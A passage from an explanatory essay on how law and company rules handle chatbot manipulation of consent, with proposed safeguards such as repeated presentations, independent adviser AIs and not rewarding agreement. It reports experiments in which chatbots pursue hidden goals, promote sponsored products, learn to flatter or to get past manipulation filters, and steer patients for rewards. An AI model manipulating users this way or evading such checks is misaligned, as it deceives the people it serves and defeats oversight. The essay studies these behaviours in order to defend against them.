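| Anthropic's constitution | Persuading people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or biases, and creating false impressions through framing or selective emphasis | Mostly, since it concerns what the model tries to do |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Steering users towards an agenda of the model's own, including by manipulation, concealment or selective emphasis | Mostly |

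Article 5 of the EU AI Act could apply to a system that nobody meant to be manipulative, because it covers techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour. According to the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model can learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback even if nobody intends it to. The guidelines exempt persuasion from the prohibition if it is open and respects people's autonomy.

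The requirement of significant harm is a bigger obstacle. Akbulut and colleagues point out that this requirement defines manipulation mainly by its outcome. They argue that developers should also examine the process, partly because the model's behaviour is the main thing testers can observe before release. A person who gave away DNA data because of a countdown timer might suffer no harm that a court would call significant, but she could still say that she never validly agreed.

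California law provides that "agreement obtained through use of dark patterns does not constitute consent". Similarly, the EU's highest court ruled in 2019 that a pre-ticked box isn't valid consent to cookies. Neither rule requires users to prove that they would have refused under a different design, which would usually be impossible. But both are limited to personal data and online tracking. The EU's Digital Services Act is broader, but it applies to online platforms such as marketplaces and social networks, so it may not cover a standalone chatbot.

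Unlike Article 5, the companies' rules don't require significant harm. Anthropic's constitution also gives its model, Claude, a test much like Breakey's sunlight test: if Claude wouldn't be comfortable revealing how it is influencing someone, it is probably manipulating them. But these rules guide what a model attempts, and Williams's models could justify their harmful advice as good for the user. OpenAI's rule also refers to the model's own agenda, which leaves a gap because a shop may supply the agenda. Salvi and colleagues tested models from both companies, along with three others, and found no significant differences in how well they promoted the sponsored books when told to.

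These rules are all harder to enforce in a conversation than on a web page. An inspector can photograph a pre-ticked box, but a chatbot writes something different for each user and may mix steering with good advice. Inspectors also can't rely much on users to notice bias or false claims. Among Salvi's readers, 22.3% said they had noticed any bias when the chatbot made an open sales pitch, and only 14.6% did when it had instructions to hide its aim. In the debating and fundraising experiments, the share of a speaker's claims that were false was almost unrelated to how much listeners thought the speaker had made up.

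Selective emphasis is even harder to detect, because every sentence can be true. Inspectors are more likely to detect it by comparing groups of users than by studying one conversation. The company running the system usually has the data needed for this comparison, so a rule giving inspectors access to it might achieve more than defining manipulation more precisely.

### Requirements for irreversible choices

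For permanent choices, a regulator or a careful company could require more than the present rules do, for example by counting consent only when the user gives the same answer to several presentations of the choice. This would turn Chwang's stable consent into a procedure and reduce the 600 agreements in the DNA example to 300. It would also stop a system from asking until it gets a yes. If each answer is independent, someone with a 20% chance of agreeing each time has less than a 1% chance of agreeing three times in a row. Someone who really wants to agree but answers carelessly 5% of the time would still pass in 86% of cases.

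A person's answers to the three presentations won't really be independent, because people remember what they said and like to be consistent. The system could also learn to produce presentations that look different but are equally persuasive. Somebody who gains nothing from the result should therefore write them, and at least one should make the best case for refusing. Even then, the procedure suits decisions about donating data better than decisions about urgent medical treatment, where a patient who gives inconsistent answers still needs care.

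Testing the system costs less than testing each user. The company shows each presentation to a different random sample of users and publishes the highest and lowest rates of agreement. If 60% agree under one presentation and 30% under another, then at least half of those who agreed under the first would not have agreed under the second. Many websites already collect such figures, though a surgeon could never gather them about her own choice of words. A regulator could use the gap to decide which systems to investigate. It wouldn't show which users had made a mistake, and it would miss people who respond in opposite directions, because their responses cancel out.

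Another possible requirement is an independent adviser, which could be an AI system. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal. Some had an interface that pointed out manipulative tactics, such as flattery or appeals to authority, as they appeared and explained what the chatbot might be trying to achieve. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's goal than the beliefs of people without it.

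In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) measured choices instead of beliefs. In their experiment, 150 people planned a trip and prepared a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes steered them. A separate program read the conversation, and when it found something suspicious, some users saw a warning from an animated dog. Users who were warned followed 53.7% of the steered recommendations, compared with 71.7% for those who had no warnings. Briefing people beforehand didn't significantly reduce compliance, and neither did making them write a reply to each warning.

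Four out of five participants never flagged a manipulative message themselves, and those who received warnings reported being no more aware of manipulation than the others did. The warnings seem to have made people more cautious without helping them recognize manipulation. This result may be unreliable because each group had only about 30 people. Even participants who got the helpful warnings followed more than half of the steered recommendations.

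Labels have been less effective. Salvi and colleagues told people that the chatbot would promote some books and marked each one "Sponsored", but 55.5% still chose a sponsored book, not significantly fewer than the 61.2% who did so without labels. A warning may work better when it explains what is wrong with a particular sentence, but the tasks were too different to be sure.

An adviser that checks another system only for known tactics would miss the shopping assistant that asks about battery life and never mentions weight. For an irreversible choice, the adviser should therefore describe the alternatives too, without relying on what the first system mentioned. It must also have no stake in the user's answer. If its makers train it on users' approval, it may learn to flatter users as the first system does.

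The third requirement, which follows from Williams's experiments, is that nobody should reward a system for getting people to agree. The rule would cover training a model, choosing between versions of a web page, and setting the commission of the company that runs it. It is the only one of the three that tries to stop a system from learning to exploit people's biases. The other two try to catch biased agreements after the system has learned to produce them, and Williams's filters showed how easily a system can learn to get past such a check.

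Companies can reward a system for getting agreement without making agreement an explicit goal. If a clinic rewards its chatbot for bookings, time spent in conversation or customer ratings, and patients who agree to surgery score well on all three, training may lead the chatbot to steer patients toward surgery. Rewarding satisfaction years later is no safer when the surgery is irreversible, because people tend to accept what they can't change. It might be better to reward understanding, for example by scoring the chatbot on whether patients can correctly state the main risks and the best reason to refuse, whatever they then decide. A chatbot could game that measure too, perhaps by drilling patients in the answers, but they would at least have heard the reason to refuse.

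A delay could also help, if the system can't contact the person during it. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people again five to ten months after the AI had talked to them about politics, its effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, they detected no effect on a new decision about donating. But in the 2025 experiments, more than a third of the effect on opinions remained after a month, so a few days may not be enough for the effect to fade.

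All these requirements should apply to refusals too. An insurer could reward a chatbot when patients turn down expensive surgery, and the chatbot could learn to quote death rates to the patients most afraid of dying. A rule that covered only agreement would not prevent this.
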